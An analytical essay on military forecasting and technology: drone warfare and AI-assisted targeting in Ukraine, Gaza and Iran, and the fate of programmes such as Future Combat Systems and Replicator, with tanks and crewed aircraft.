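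The most useful evidence comes from the assault units that Watling studied. They spend several days finding and cutting off the defenders, then pin them down with drones, artillery and jamming before armour and infantry attack, often in bad weather. Two of their commanders put losses in successful attacks at about 5% in favourable terrain and 10% in difficult terrain, compared with up to 50% in failed assaults that did not use these methods. This suggests combined-arms attacks can still work, but two commanders are a small sample, and comparing successful attacks with failed ones exaggerates the benefit. Each attack also takes five to ten days to win one small sector.

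Control of the air close to the ground may matter more than any one of the three explanations allows. Small Wars Journal credits a successful Ukrainian counterattack in Dnipropetrovsk region in February 2026 to local superiority in drones. An article from the Hoover Institution argues that armour will need air superiority again, and that drones that hunt other drones would help achieve it. If so, attackers need control of the air, as Salinas and LeVay argue, but fighter aircraft alone cannot provide it, as Zagorodnyuk argues.

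Biddle's account fits the loss rates and the timing best of the three. Its weak point is that drones are now cheap enough to chase single soldiers. Only an attack by a skilled army with real control of the air, against a defender with plenty of drones, could properly test the three views against each other. Until then, a country that copies Ukraine's methods would be taking a risk. In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, Justin Bronk of RUSI advises Western forces against copying them, given the trouble Ukraine has had.

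### The Soviet forecasts after Ukraine

Ukraine is a much better test of the Soviet forecasts than the Gulf War was, because both armies inherited Soviet methods and neither collapsed quickly. The table covers the main predictions on Krepinevich's list, except those about robots and energy weapons, and adds one about the shape of the battlefield.

| Soviet prediction | Result in Ukraine by 2026 |
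|---|---|
| Conventional weapons become at least ten times as destructive | Probably true per round against single targets, but not for total losses |
| Quality matters more than quantity | Mostly wrong so far, since both sides need huge numbers of cheap weapons |
| Front and rear merge | Partly right, though most FPV kills are still within three kilometres of the line |
| Strikes fall across a whole country almost at once | Russia tried this in 2022 without paralysing Ukraine |
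| A defender who waits for the attack loses | Wrong |
| Non-nuclear strikes can decide a war | Not so far |
| Small, scattered units fight with gaps between them and suffer heavy losses | Right |

The last prediction is the most impressive. As Kaushal and Cranny-Evans recount, Soviet theorists of the 1980s expected precision weapons to force armies to disperse into units the size of a battalion or regiment, with mines and artillery covering the gaps and no safe areas. Units in Ukraine have spread out even further, into groups of two to five soldiers. General Slipchenko, a later theorist of "non-contact" war, also foresaw a fragmented battlefield, but he expected missiles rather than small drones to cause it.

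The evidence for the tenfold gain is thin but points in its favour. Ukrainian gunners expect to need 8 to 10 rounds to destroy a soft target, far fewer than the 480 rockets that the journalist saw Russia fire at one position. But guided weapons have not made massed fire unnecessary. Russia was still firing some 45,000 rounds a day in the summer of 2024. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found that weeks with more Lancet strikes tended to have slightly less Russian shelling, but the correlations were only about −0.3, and their test of which came first was not statistically significant.

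Strategic strikes have disappointed their advocates most. Years of missiles and drones have damaged Ukraine's power grid and economy without ending the war. Slipchenko thought Russia would need up to 9,000 long-range precision weapons, and at the recent rate of almost a thousand attack drones a night, Russia could launch that many drones in about ten days. But a drone carries far less explosive than the missiles he imagined, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans suggest that only 8 to 10% may get through.

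The claim that a defender who waits for the first blow will lose was plainly wrong about Ukraine. Ukraine absorbed that blow, kept much of its air defence working and was still fighting more than four years later. The theorists were right that a defender could break up attacks as they formed. Ukrainian units routinely do this, for instance by mining the routes they expect Russian troops to take, and they did not have to strike before the war began to do it. But Ukraine faced a badly planned invasion and had a great deal of foreign help, so a smaller country without allies might still lose in the first weeks. Russian military writers still expect the opening period to decide any war with NATO.

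## Autonomy and AI targeting in combat: Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

By late 2026, software was steering many attack drones into their targets in Ukraine, and software had helped the Israeli and American armed forces draw up target lists. But in nearly every attack for which there is good evidence, a person still chose or approved the target. The table is ordered from sensor to weapon.

| Step | What software did | What people still did |
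|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sorted drone video, messages and intercepted conversations | Flew most scout drones and watched their video |
| Identify | Labelled shapes as tanks, trucks or people | Worked out whose they were and whether they were genuine |
| Locate | Followed moving vehicles and guided long-range drones without satellite navigation | Planned the routes and marked the target |
| Decide | Suggested and ranked targets, and helped to match them with aircraft and weapons | Approved the strikes, sometimes within seconds |
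| Strike | Steered the last few hundred metres | Flew the rest of the way |
| Assess | Helped to sort the video | Judged what the weapon had hit |

The likeliest exception is the V2U, a Russian drone that appears to choose its own targets.

### Sorting what the sensors collect

Ukrainian soldiers' group chats can carry thousands of messages a day, many of which report sightings of Russian equipment but follow no standard format. A program called Griselda picks out names, places and events from these chats and from intercepted Russian conversations, then puts them on a map. Griselda's founder estimates in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that the program saves 99% of the labour of transcribing and sorting, though drone crews may still have to fly out to check a report.

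CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* reports that Ukrainian drone units using software to help identify targets have sometimes cut the time from detecting a target to destroying it to just over 30 seconds. Like Zagorodnyuk's "seconds", this figure must be a best case, with the weapon already close by.

### How a drone locks on

Once an FPV pilot has marked a truck on the screen, a computer on the drone takes over. In the version made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, one program follows the truck from frame to frame and another flies the drone, while a neural network updates the truck's outline as it moves. Simpler versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose the truck when it drives into shade. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists this kind of target locking among the narrow, predictable tasks that a model can often do without a large processor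 or a link to a data centre. The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100.

Jamming drowns out the radio signal between the pilot and the drone, but it doesn't affect the drone's onboard camera and computer. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that protect tanks and guns usually reach 200 to 300 metres. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a Le Monde report that one module, the TFL-1, steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres. The pilot can therefore mark the target before the drone enters the jammed area. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone then covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. Where jammers cover a much larger area, another widely used system can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the far side.

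The software also helps when nobody is jamming. Hills can block the signal, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which kept its lock on the target after losing the signal. This is good evidence that the method works, but one video is not enough to tell how often it does.

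### Hit rates with and without the software

The best-known figures come from CSIS's interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, gave a similar figure in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*.

| Source | Without the software | With it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews |
| Azhnyuk | 20% | 80% | Maker's preliminary results from one brigade |
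| Watling and Reynolds | 20–40% | No figure | Fieldwork with Ukrainian units |
| FPV veteran | 43% | No figure | Account of his own service |

None of these figures comes from a controlled test in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. CSIS calls the gain three- to fourfold, although the midpoints of its ranges imply fivefold. It also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50% of the time without help, so the software would multiply their hit rate by 1.4 to 2.7.

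The veteran's figures are another reason for doubt. Even without jamming, he would have hit only 62% of the time. About one in seven of his unjammed drones failed to explode, which no guidance can fix, so even perfect steering would have given him only about 85%. To reach 80%, the software would therefore have to overcome jamming and correct nearly all the pilots' other mistakes. The high figures may count any drone that arrives as a success. CSIS explains that Ukrainian crews expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius, which means the drone will probably reach a tank but may miss its weak points.

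Accounts also differ on how well the software works. Euromaidan Press quotes an operator who called it "raw, unfinished tech" and said it struggled with a vehicle on uneven ground, while CSIS says one system can hit vehicles moving at 80 kilometres an hour. Russia makes similar claims. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* cites a Russian figure of 77.7% for the Lancet by mid-2024, but the Lancet is a larger and much more expensive weapon.

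A doubling of the hit rate is easy to believe, because the mechanism is simple and both armies keep investing in it. A fourfold gain probably applies to inexperienced pilots under heavy jamming. Either gain would ease the pilot shortage that Petraeus gives as a reason for full autonomy. If each drone is twice as likely to hit, the same pilots can hit twice as many targets while still choosing each target themselves.

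When jamming cuts the link, the pilot loses the video as well as the controls and cannot see what the drone hit. Unless a second drone is watching, the crew has to guess, which is another reason to be cautious about the hit rates crews report.

### How many drones carry it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of nearly two million drones of all kinds. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the true total might be much higher. She estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of their 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance. If half of a fixed number of drones become three or four times as likely to hit, total hits rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5, well below the article's figure of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power".

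Ukraine seems to have moved a long way towards that goal. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that the software spread to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. He gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether most Ukrainian drones now carry it.

Many units have instead responded to jamming by using drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The state bought 374,000 of them in 2025 and had received over 92% of that number again by April 2026, the Ukrainian news site Censor.net reported in *Ministry of Defense allows adjustment of contract prices for fiber-optic drones*. An industry executive told Euromaidan Press that the cable had proved far more effective than AI targeting. The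 cable keeps the pilot's picture clear until impact, but it limits the drone's range to 10 kilometres at most, according to CSIS, and the price of the fibre has swung by a factor of two to six.

So the software has its clearest advantage on drones that fly further than any cable can reach. From the spring of 2026, Axe reports, Ukrainian "middle-strike" drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, found that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace. RSIS also notes that Russia had its first monthly net loss of territory in years in May 2026, as these strikes increased. The strikes may have contributed to that loss, but the Russian offensive had already been slowing for several months. If they did cause it, they would be the best evidence so far that terminal guidance can affect a campaign and not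 only a single attack.

### Drones that choose for themselves

The main evidence that the V2U is autonomous comes from captured drones. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian technicians found none of the radio equipment an operator would need to control the drone, but found a computer able to run recognition software. V2Us have also flown through jamming, selected targets independently and stayed in groups by recognising visual markings on each other. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. V2U attacks have caused civilian casualties.

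The V2U's missing radio is weaker evidence than it seems that the drone chooses its own targets, because a person could have given it one before take-off. The Kyiv Independent describes a Ukrainian trial in which an American V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a car that people had picked as the target, and a cheap attack drone used the pictures to find it without help. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes, but it recovered. The V2U's observed behaviour is therefore better evidence than its parts. An attack on a moving vehicle that nobody could have photographed beforehand would be strong evidence that the drone had chosen the target itself.

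CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote a few months later, is inconsistent on this point. It says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but also that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements could both be true if "end-to-end" means that a machine plans its own mission from a general goal. A weapon can be autonomous without doing that, and the V2U is probably such a weapon. It is not known how often the V2U has attacked targets it chose itself, and nothing published suggests thousands of such attacks a month, the scale that would confirm the forecasts.

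The evidence for swarms is weaker. In early 2025 CSIS found only small experiments in Ukraine and no drones that communicated, made decisions and adapted together. V2Us that follow each other's markings come closer to this, but staying in formation is much easier than dividing up targets.

Manufacturers advertise more than this. The Ukrainian company ZIR describes software that can search a chosen zone and attack what it finds, and Azhnyuk hopes full autonomy will multiply the power of Ukraine's FPV drones by 100. But he told the Kyiv Independent that while full autonomy is possible in one-off demonstrations, using it on a large scale is a completely different challenge. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI. She is a careful observer, but three of the CSIS studies and press reports that outsiders rely on most for hit rates, quantities and the V2U are based on her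 work, so they don't independently confirm one another.

The main obstacle is identifying targets. Bondar told the newspaper that the software could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. This is partly because Ukraine's huge collection of combat video comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras. Near the front, an army could reduce the risk of hitting its own soldiers by letting drones attack anything that moves where it has no troops, but any civilians still living there would be at risk.

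People also kept control of some of Ukraine's most successful long-range weapons. The Lyutyi drone reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It follows a route that may have more than 1,000 waypoints, but a person usually steers its final approach. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine’s Drone War*, credits the success of Ukraine's sea drones to satellite links that let operators steer them throughout the mission. By his estimate, Ukraine has destroyed or damaged about 30% of the naval force built around Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

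### Ground robots: supply first

Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions in 2026, according to defence ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Missions of all kinds rose from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October, according to Farrell (2026) in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The October figure is about a thousand missions a day, or roughly one a day for each kilometre of front.

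These robots carry ammunition, water and batteries forward and bring wounded soldiers back. *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) reports that supply and evacuation make up about 19 of every 20 tasks in the units that use them most. If that share held everywhere, about 1,600 of October's missions had other purposes, including mine-laying, reconnaissance and attacks. One battalion commander said in November that robots handled about 80% of the front-line supply of Ukraine's Third Army Corps (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026). Kasapoğlu gives a figure of 90% of all "military activity" in places such as Pokrovsk, but seems to have meant supply, since flying drones do most of the fighting.

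The growth in missions is almost certainly real, because purchases of robots have also risen. By July 2026 the ministry had bought over 22,000 robots that year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to thepublic.info's *Since the start of 2026 the Ministry of Defence has procured more*. But the mission count is biased, because units log only successful missions and earn points for them, which they can spend on equipment. Nobody outside the ministry can tell how many robots failed to arrive, so the count does not show how reliable they are.

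Ukraine's figures for Russian robots are less reliable. In November 2026, one official claim was that over 4,000 had been hit that year, but the General Staff's total since 2022 was only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Either the two counts use different definitions or at least one is wrong.

Attacks by robots alone are still rare enough that reporters describe them individually. In December 2024, near Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions without any infantry. They cleared mines and fired machine guns, and CSIS reports that they destroyed the positions. In April 2026 Ukrainian units reportedly seized a position using only ground robots and drones. A larger attempt failed that autumn, when Russian drones defeated 28 armed robots. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian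 lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) thinks this defeat will matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands more robots. That may be so, but a second wave would face the same drones unless Ukraine first found a way to stop them.

People steered the robots at Lyptsi by remote control, and in 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to develop autonomous navigation for ground vehicles. The mission totals are therefore strong evidence that unmanned vehicles can replace trucks and drivers near the front, but little evidence about AI. They fit one part of Ding and Dafoe's argument, that a new technology's largest military effects may come in supply rather than combat.

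### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel used AI more at the "decide" step. Its Gospel system combines phone messages, satellite images, drone video and seismic readings to suggest bases, compounds and homes that Hamas may be using. According to press reports cited by CSIS, officers working by hand had found about 50 targets a year, while Gospel can suggest more than 100 a day. Analysts review the suggestions and pass approved targets to the armed forces through an app.

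That is an increase of more than 700 times, but software does not explain all of it. Israel also decided to target everyone with ties to Hamas, including junior members, which would have lengthened the list whatever tools the analysts used. Commanders pressed the analysts for more names as well.

The number of people checking the list did not grow to match. One analyst admitted spending 20 seconds on each target and contributing "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of ...". At that speed, one person could approve 180 targets an hour. A human formally made the final decision, but nobody can weigh the evidence against a stranger in 20 seconds. These accounts come from anonymous officers, so they do not establish how common such quick checks were.

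Israeli officers told the New York Times that face-recognition software at checkpoints worked poorly on grainy images and partly covered faces, and sometimes wrongly linked people to Hamas. Soldiers detained people the software matched to a wanted list. Guards tended to trust the software over their own judgement, which weakened human review as a safeguard against its errors.

A constant error rate does more harm as the list of targets grows. If 5% of targets are wrong, 50 targets a year produce two or three mistakes a year, while 100 targets a day produce five mistakes a day. Gaza's health ministry has counted tens of thousands of deaths in the war, but the public has no way to tell how many resulted from a faulty suggestion by the software. Many deaths did not require such an error, because commanders decide how many bystanders they are willing to kill to destroy a building the software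 suggests.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its 2026 war on Iran. AI tools combined intelligence from different sources and helped to rank the targets and build "strike packages", the groups of aircraft and weapons sent on a mission. The list of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours shows how much faster planning has become since 1991, when a planning cycle took two days.

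It is harder to say how much of that speed came from AI. The Americans had been studying Iran for decades and presumably already knew many of the fixed sites. They also had far more guided weapons and better networks than in 1991. In a fair test, two staffs would have the same intelligence and only one would use the software. The Air Force's DASH experiments tried to do this on a small scale.

The software also covered only part of the work. CSIS describes Maven, the main American system, as a tool for intelligence and targeting. It was not built to plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones. People still flew many of the missions. After Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft.

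The totals also do not show how many targets were correct or how many civilians died. If 99% of 13,000 targets were correct, 130 were wrong, and at 95% it would be 650. Militaries can use fast software and still have people check the targets. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts one eight-hour shift, which a large air force could arrange if its commanders thought it worthwhile.

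The number of targets struck measures effort rather than results. A planner can raise it by accepting weaker evidence, listing each building in a compound separately or bombing the same site again because nobody knows whether the first attack worked. An empty shed also counts the same as a missile launcher. In 2006 about 5,000 Israeli strike missions did not stop Hezbollah's rockets. In Gaza, Israel had a far longer list of targets, but Hamas still controlled part of the territory when a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war.

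### The links that now hold the chain back

AI has improved the strike step most in Ukraine and the decide step most in Gaza and Iran. The more a step improves, the less there is left to gain from it. If nothing else changes, raising a drone's hit rate from 20% to 80% makes the whole chain four times as likely to succeed, but raising it from 80% to 100% would make success only 25% more likely.

Target identification is now the greatest limit on autonomy, and the enemy can make it harder. Because drones were good at finding vehicles, Russian forces moved some troops and supplies with horses and donkeys. A model trained on pictures of trucks will miss these animals until it is retrained, and a drone using the retrained model could hit a farmer's animals.

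Damage assessment has gained the least from AI. If a system produces 1,000 targets a day and all are struck, somebody has to check 1,000 strikes, and any target left unchecked may go back on the list. Weapons can also run short. The Americans used roughly 18,000 guided weapons in the 2003 air campaign against Iraq. At two per target, striking 1,000 targets a day would use up that many in nine days.

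Petraeus and Flanagan's prediction that the side waiting for human approval will lose has little support so far, since people still oversaw the half-minute strikes in Ukraine. Drone strikes have not become much less labour-intensive either. CSIS counts three to six people for a single FPV attack, including an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to approve it. In Gaza, human approval became nominal and so quick that it hardly slowed anything down. The slow part there was political, because persuading an armed movement to give up may take years, even when the targets are well chosen and each building takes only minutes to destroy.

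## Weapons bought, cancelled and kept: tanks, crewed aircraft and large ships

Armed forces often have to act on a forecast years before a war can test it. Since 2003 the Pentagon has twice started a major programme because it believed predictions like those of Owens and Horowitz. The US Army tried to replace heavy armour with information in Future Combat Systems, and in 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous drones in a programme called Replicator. Both programmes fell far short of their goals, while governments kept buying the tanks, fighter aircraft and large warships that forecasters have repeatedly called obsolete.

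### Future Combat Systems: information instead of armour

The Army began developing Future Combat Systems (FCS) in May 2003. It was the largest programme the Army had ever planned, and would have replaced most of the Army's fighting vehicles, including the Abrams tank, with light vehicles, drones, robots and sensors joined by a wireless network. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) describes the idea as replacing mass with superior information. Soldiers would see the enemy first and fire first, so they would not need armour thick enough to survive a hit.

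The vehicles had to be light because the Army wanted to send a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours and then move it around the war zone in medium-sized C-130 transport aircraft. To be carried ready to fight in a C-130, a vehicle has to weigh less than 20 tons, while an Abrams tank weighs about 70. According to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), the weight limit and transport by C-130 were the only requirements the Army refused to compromise on.

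A lightly armoured vehicle needs extremely good information. If a brigade's route passes ten ambushes and its sensors have a 90% chance of spotting each one in time, there is a 65% chance that they miss at least one. A light vehicle is much less likely than an Abrams to survive the attack that follows. The designers planned other protection too, including devices to shoot down incoming missiles, but they relied on information for much of the protection that armour would otherwise provide.

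The Army already had reasons to doubt this. In 2002 its sensors had missed more than half of the enemy positions in the Shah-i-Kot valley. In April 2003, a month before FCS development began, three Iraqi brigades surprised Lieutenant Colonel Marcone's battalion at the Euphrates, and his men fought them with heavy tanks.

RAND traces some of the Army's confidence to war games. The organisers meant the games to expose problems, but the Army came to treat them as proof that the concept worked. The programme was based partly on the assumption that its forces would know a great deal about the enemy, and a game built on that assumption will favour a light brigade.

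GAO criticised the programme for more practical reasons. Francis (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told a Senate subcommittee that FCS "was not executable" with any reasonable amount of time, money or engineering effort. In 2003 only 40% of its critical technologies were close to mature, although Pentagon policy required all of them to be. The Army had allowed five and a half years for development, less than a single weapon usually takes. Its estimate of the software needed grew from 33 million lines of code to 114 million. Two separate radio programmes that the network depended on also ran late. By 2009 the Army had spent about 60% of the development money, but it had only a preliminary design and had not shown that the whole system would work.

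The vehicles had also grown from 19 tons to 29, which made them too heavy for the C-130, so the Army gave up on carrying them in it. The Army had justified their thin armour by the need to fit them on that aircraft, but they still weighed less than half as much as an Abrams.

The Army estimated the full cost at $159 billion. In 2007 it cut the number of systems from 18 to 14, but the estimate stayed about the same, and the date for the first usable brigade slipped from 2010 to 2015. Army generals disputed GAO's findings, and DefenceTalk's *GAO Report Mischaracterizes Army Efforts on FCS* (2009) quotes one who did not know how the auditors had arrived at a $21 billion cost increase. But the Army's own leaders had doubted the programme from the start. IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated* reports that General Peter Schoomaker, a former chief of staff,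 put its chance of success at 28%. That figure is believable for a programme that needs dozens of new technologies at once. If forty technologies each have an independent 97% chance of being ready, the chance that all forty will be ready is 30%.

Robert Gates, the defence secretary, cancelled FCS in 2009, after the Army had spent about $14 billion. He mainly objected to the premise that information could make up for thinner armour, which he said did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also disliked the contract, and pointed out that the plan had no role for the more heavily armoured, mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion.

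RAND concludes that the Army's intent was largely correct and that the execution failed. That seems too generous, because part of the intent was to trade armour for information, which works only if the enemy doesn't have the information too. GAO's evidence shows that the Army could not build FCS on time, and Gates's evidence shows that it did not suit an insurgency. Neither shows how FCS would have done against a regular army, but Ukraine gives some indication. Both sides there can see most of what moves near the front, and crews have responded by adding armour, cages and jammers.

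Francis praised the programme's decision to design a combat network deliberately instead of patching one together, and its special unit that tested new equipment with soldiers. But the Army still depends on the Abrams and the Bradley, both designed in the 1970s. For 2027 it requested $840 million for the XM30, the planned replacement for the Bradley. The House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting this to $320 million because the money was "early to need", meaning requested before it was needed.

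War on the Rocks lists TSAT, a $3.2 billion satellite programme, as another cancellation in 2009, the year FCS ended. TSAT was to be the backbone of the military's global data network. Gates cancelled it mainly because of its cost, although it was roughly on schedule.

### Replicator and the money that may not arrive

Replicator was almost the opposite of FCS. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023 that the Pentagon would field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Many were existing products, such as the Switchblade 600 attack drone, and all were meant to be cheap enough to lose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, and to make China spend more on shooting down each drone than it had cost to buy. Officials stressed that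 the drones would supplement expensive weapons, not replace them. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for the programme over three budget years.

By August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds of systems, according to officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is secret (The Washington Times, 2025). MeriTalk reported more favourably that the programme had made major progress and had thousands more drones on contract, but the promise was to field them. Even several thousand would have been few compared with the number Ukraine was using up, which observers had estimated at as many as 10,000 a month in 2023.

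According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Responsible Statecraft, some of the chosen systems were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to make. A few existed only as concepts when the Pentagon selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. FCS had run into similar trouble with its network. Krepinevich wrote in 1992 that integration would be the hardest part for America's rivals to copy, and it has proved very hard for the Americans as well.

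One forecast about Replicator was accurate. In October 2023 Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a congressional committee that the Pentagon's buying system could not meet such a timetable except in very limited circumstances. He was predicting how an institution with a long record would behave, which is probably easier than predicting a technology.

Although Replicator failed, it cost a small fraction of what FCS did, some of its drones reached troops, and no unit had given up its older weapons to make room for them.

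In 2025 the Pentagon moved the programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. Its work on shooting down enemy drones went to a separate task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that DAWG received $225.9 million for 2026 and that the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. However, Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that most of the 2027 request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that Congress can use to pass one-off spending outside the annual defence bill. The table compares DAWG with older kinds of forces, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

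| Request for 2027 | Annual budget ($ billion) | One-off money ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG | 1.00 | 53.6 |
| Drones to fly with crewed fighters | 2.58 | None |
| F-35 fighters (85 aircraft) | 9.07 | 12.31 |
| F-47, a new crewed fighter | 5.04 | None |
| Aircraft carriers, new and refuelled | 9.49 | 0.07 |
| New battleship | 1.84 | None |
| Uncrewed ships and submarines | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Abrams tank upgrades (22 tanks) | 1.13 | None |

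In mid-October Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was still asking for $50 billion in one-off funding for autonomous systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). On 23 November Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence spending bill, said Congress was "out of time" to pass it (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

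The Senate's draft of the annual bill would provide only a small part of the money requested for drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion for DAWG, bringing its total to about $4 billion, which is 7% of the request but some 18 times its 2026 budget. The House committee's version would give it $1 billion. By comparison, the Senate draft provides $40.6 billion for long-term contracts to produce nine existing types of missile, and adds $4.1 billion for 25 F-35s on top of the 32 in the annual request.

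The senators had a reasonable argument for preferring annual budgets, because almost a year after Congress passed a similar one-off package in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half the money. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if reconciliation failed, the department might have to "sacrifice" some of its most sophisticated weapons to pay for drones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The Pentagon would show much more confidence in the forecasts by giving up ships or fighters for drones than by asking for extra money.

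### Tanks

People who call a weapon obsolete may mean that it has become more vulnerable, that armies have to use it differently, or that it is no longer worth having. Only the last is a reason to scrap it, and it does not follow from the other two.

Tanks have survived such claims before. In October 1973 Egyptian infantry with Soviet Sagger guided missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks, some of which had attacked with little infantry or artillery support, and commentators declared the tank finished. The Israelis began using artillery, mortars and infantry to suppress the missile crews, and within three weeks their armour had crossed the Suez Canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. Israel went on to build its own tank, the Merkava, and later fitted it with a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

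This is a good reason to be careful with predictions about tanks, but it does not prove that tanks will recover again. A Sagger operator had to steer the missile by eye from within three kilometres, so shellfire could spoil his aim. An FPV pilot can sit in a cellar much further back, and the drone can attack the tank from above or behind, where the armour is thinnest.

Tanks have clearly become more vulnerable in the war in Ukraine, and both armies now use them differently. The tanks spend most of their time hidden, often firing from a distance like artillery, and join assaults only after long preparation. Yet neither army has given them up. Russia still builds new tanks and repairs old ones, and in 2025 Ukraine received retired Abrams tanks from Australia. Because these were a gift, accepting them does not show that Ukraine would have bought them instead of drones, but Ukraine still had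 to find crews, fuel and mechanics for them.

The US Marine Corps did give up its tanks. In 2020 its commandant, General David Berger, announced that it would disband all its tank battalions, and it handed the vehicles to the Army. Berger planned for small units to fight China from Pacific islands with missiles and drones, and a 70-ton tank is hard to land and supply there. He also expected the Army to provide heavy armour when the Marines needed it. These reasons were specific to the Marines, so an army that has to defend Poland could accept them all and still buy tanks.

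Paul Van Riper, who had sunk the American fleet in the Millennium Challenge war game, became one of Berger's fiercest critics. He and other retired generals objected that the Marines were giving up proven weapons before the replacements had arrived. The cuts to artillery may prove the bigger mistake. Berger planned to cut the number of gun batteries from 21 to five, a target later raised to seven. Two years after he made that plan, the invasion of Ukraine showed how much armies still relied on guns. Rockets and missiles were to do much of the guns' work, but they are more expensive and harder to replace in a long war.

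Several European countries have reached the opposite conclusion about tanks. Between 2022 and 2025, Poland ordered 366 Abrams and 360 South Korean K2s. Germany, Norway, Lithuania and others ordered the newest version of the German Leopard 2. These buyers are close to Russia and have watched the war carefully, although they placed many of the orders before FPV drones dominated the front.

The American figures are more ambiguous. The Army is developing a lighter Abrams, but its 2027 request includes only 22 upgraded tanks. At that rate, modernising 1,000 would take about 45 years. This pace is enough to keep a factory and a skilled workforce going, but it does not suggest that the Army sees tanks as its most urgent need.

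Petraeus's advice to scrap the armoured battalions therefore has little support. The evidence from Ukraine fits much better with the weaker claim that armies need fewer tanks than before and should spend more on protecting them.

### Crewed aircraft

In 1957, a British defence review led by the minister Duncan Sandys concluded that missiles would take over the work of crewed fighters, and the government cancelled most of the new fighters it was developing. Sandys was right that missiles would become extremely important, but the Royal Air Force still flies crewed fighters, many of them bought from or built with other countries.

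In Ukraine, ground-based missiles keep each side's aircraft away from the other's territory. Russian aircraft therefore release their glide bombs from long range, and Ukraine uses its fighters largely to shoot down drones and cruise missiles. These aircraft are more vulnerable over enemy territory than American aircraft were in 1991, but both sides would be worse off without them.

The 2026 war with Iran was more favourable to crewed aircraft, which carried out much of the American campaign. But Iran was a fairly easy opponent, because Israeli strikes in 2024 and 2025 had already damaged its air defences. The rescue of two airmen also involved 155 aircraft, which nobody would have sent to recover a drone. Avoiding such rescues is one of the strongest arguments for leaving people out of the cockpit.

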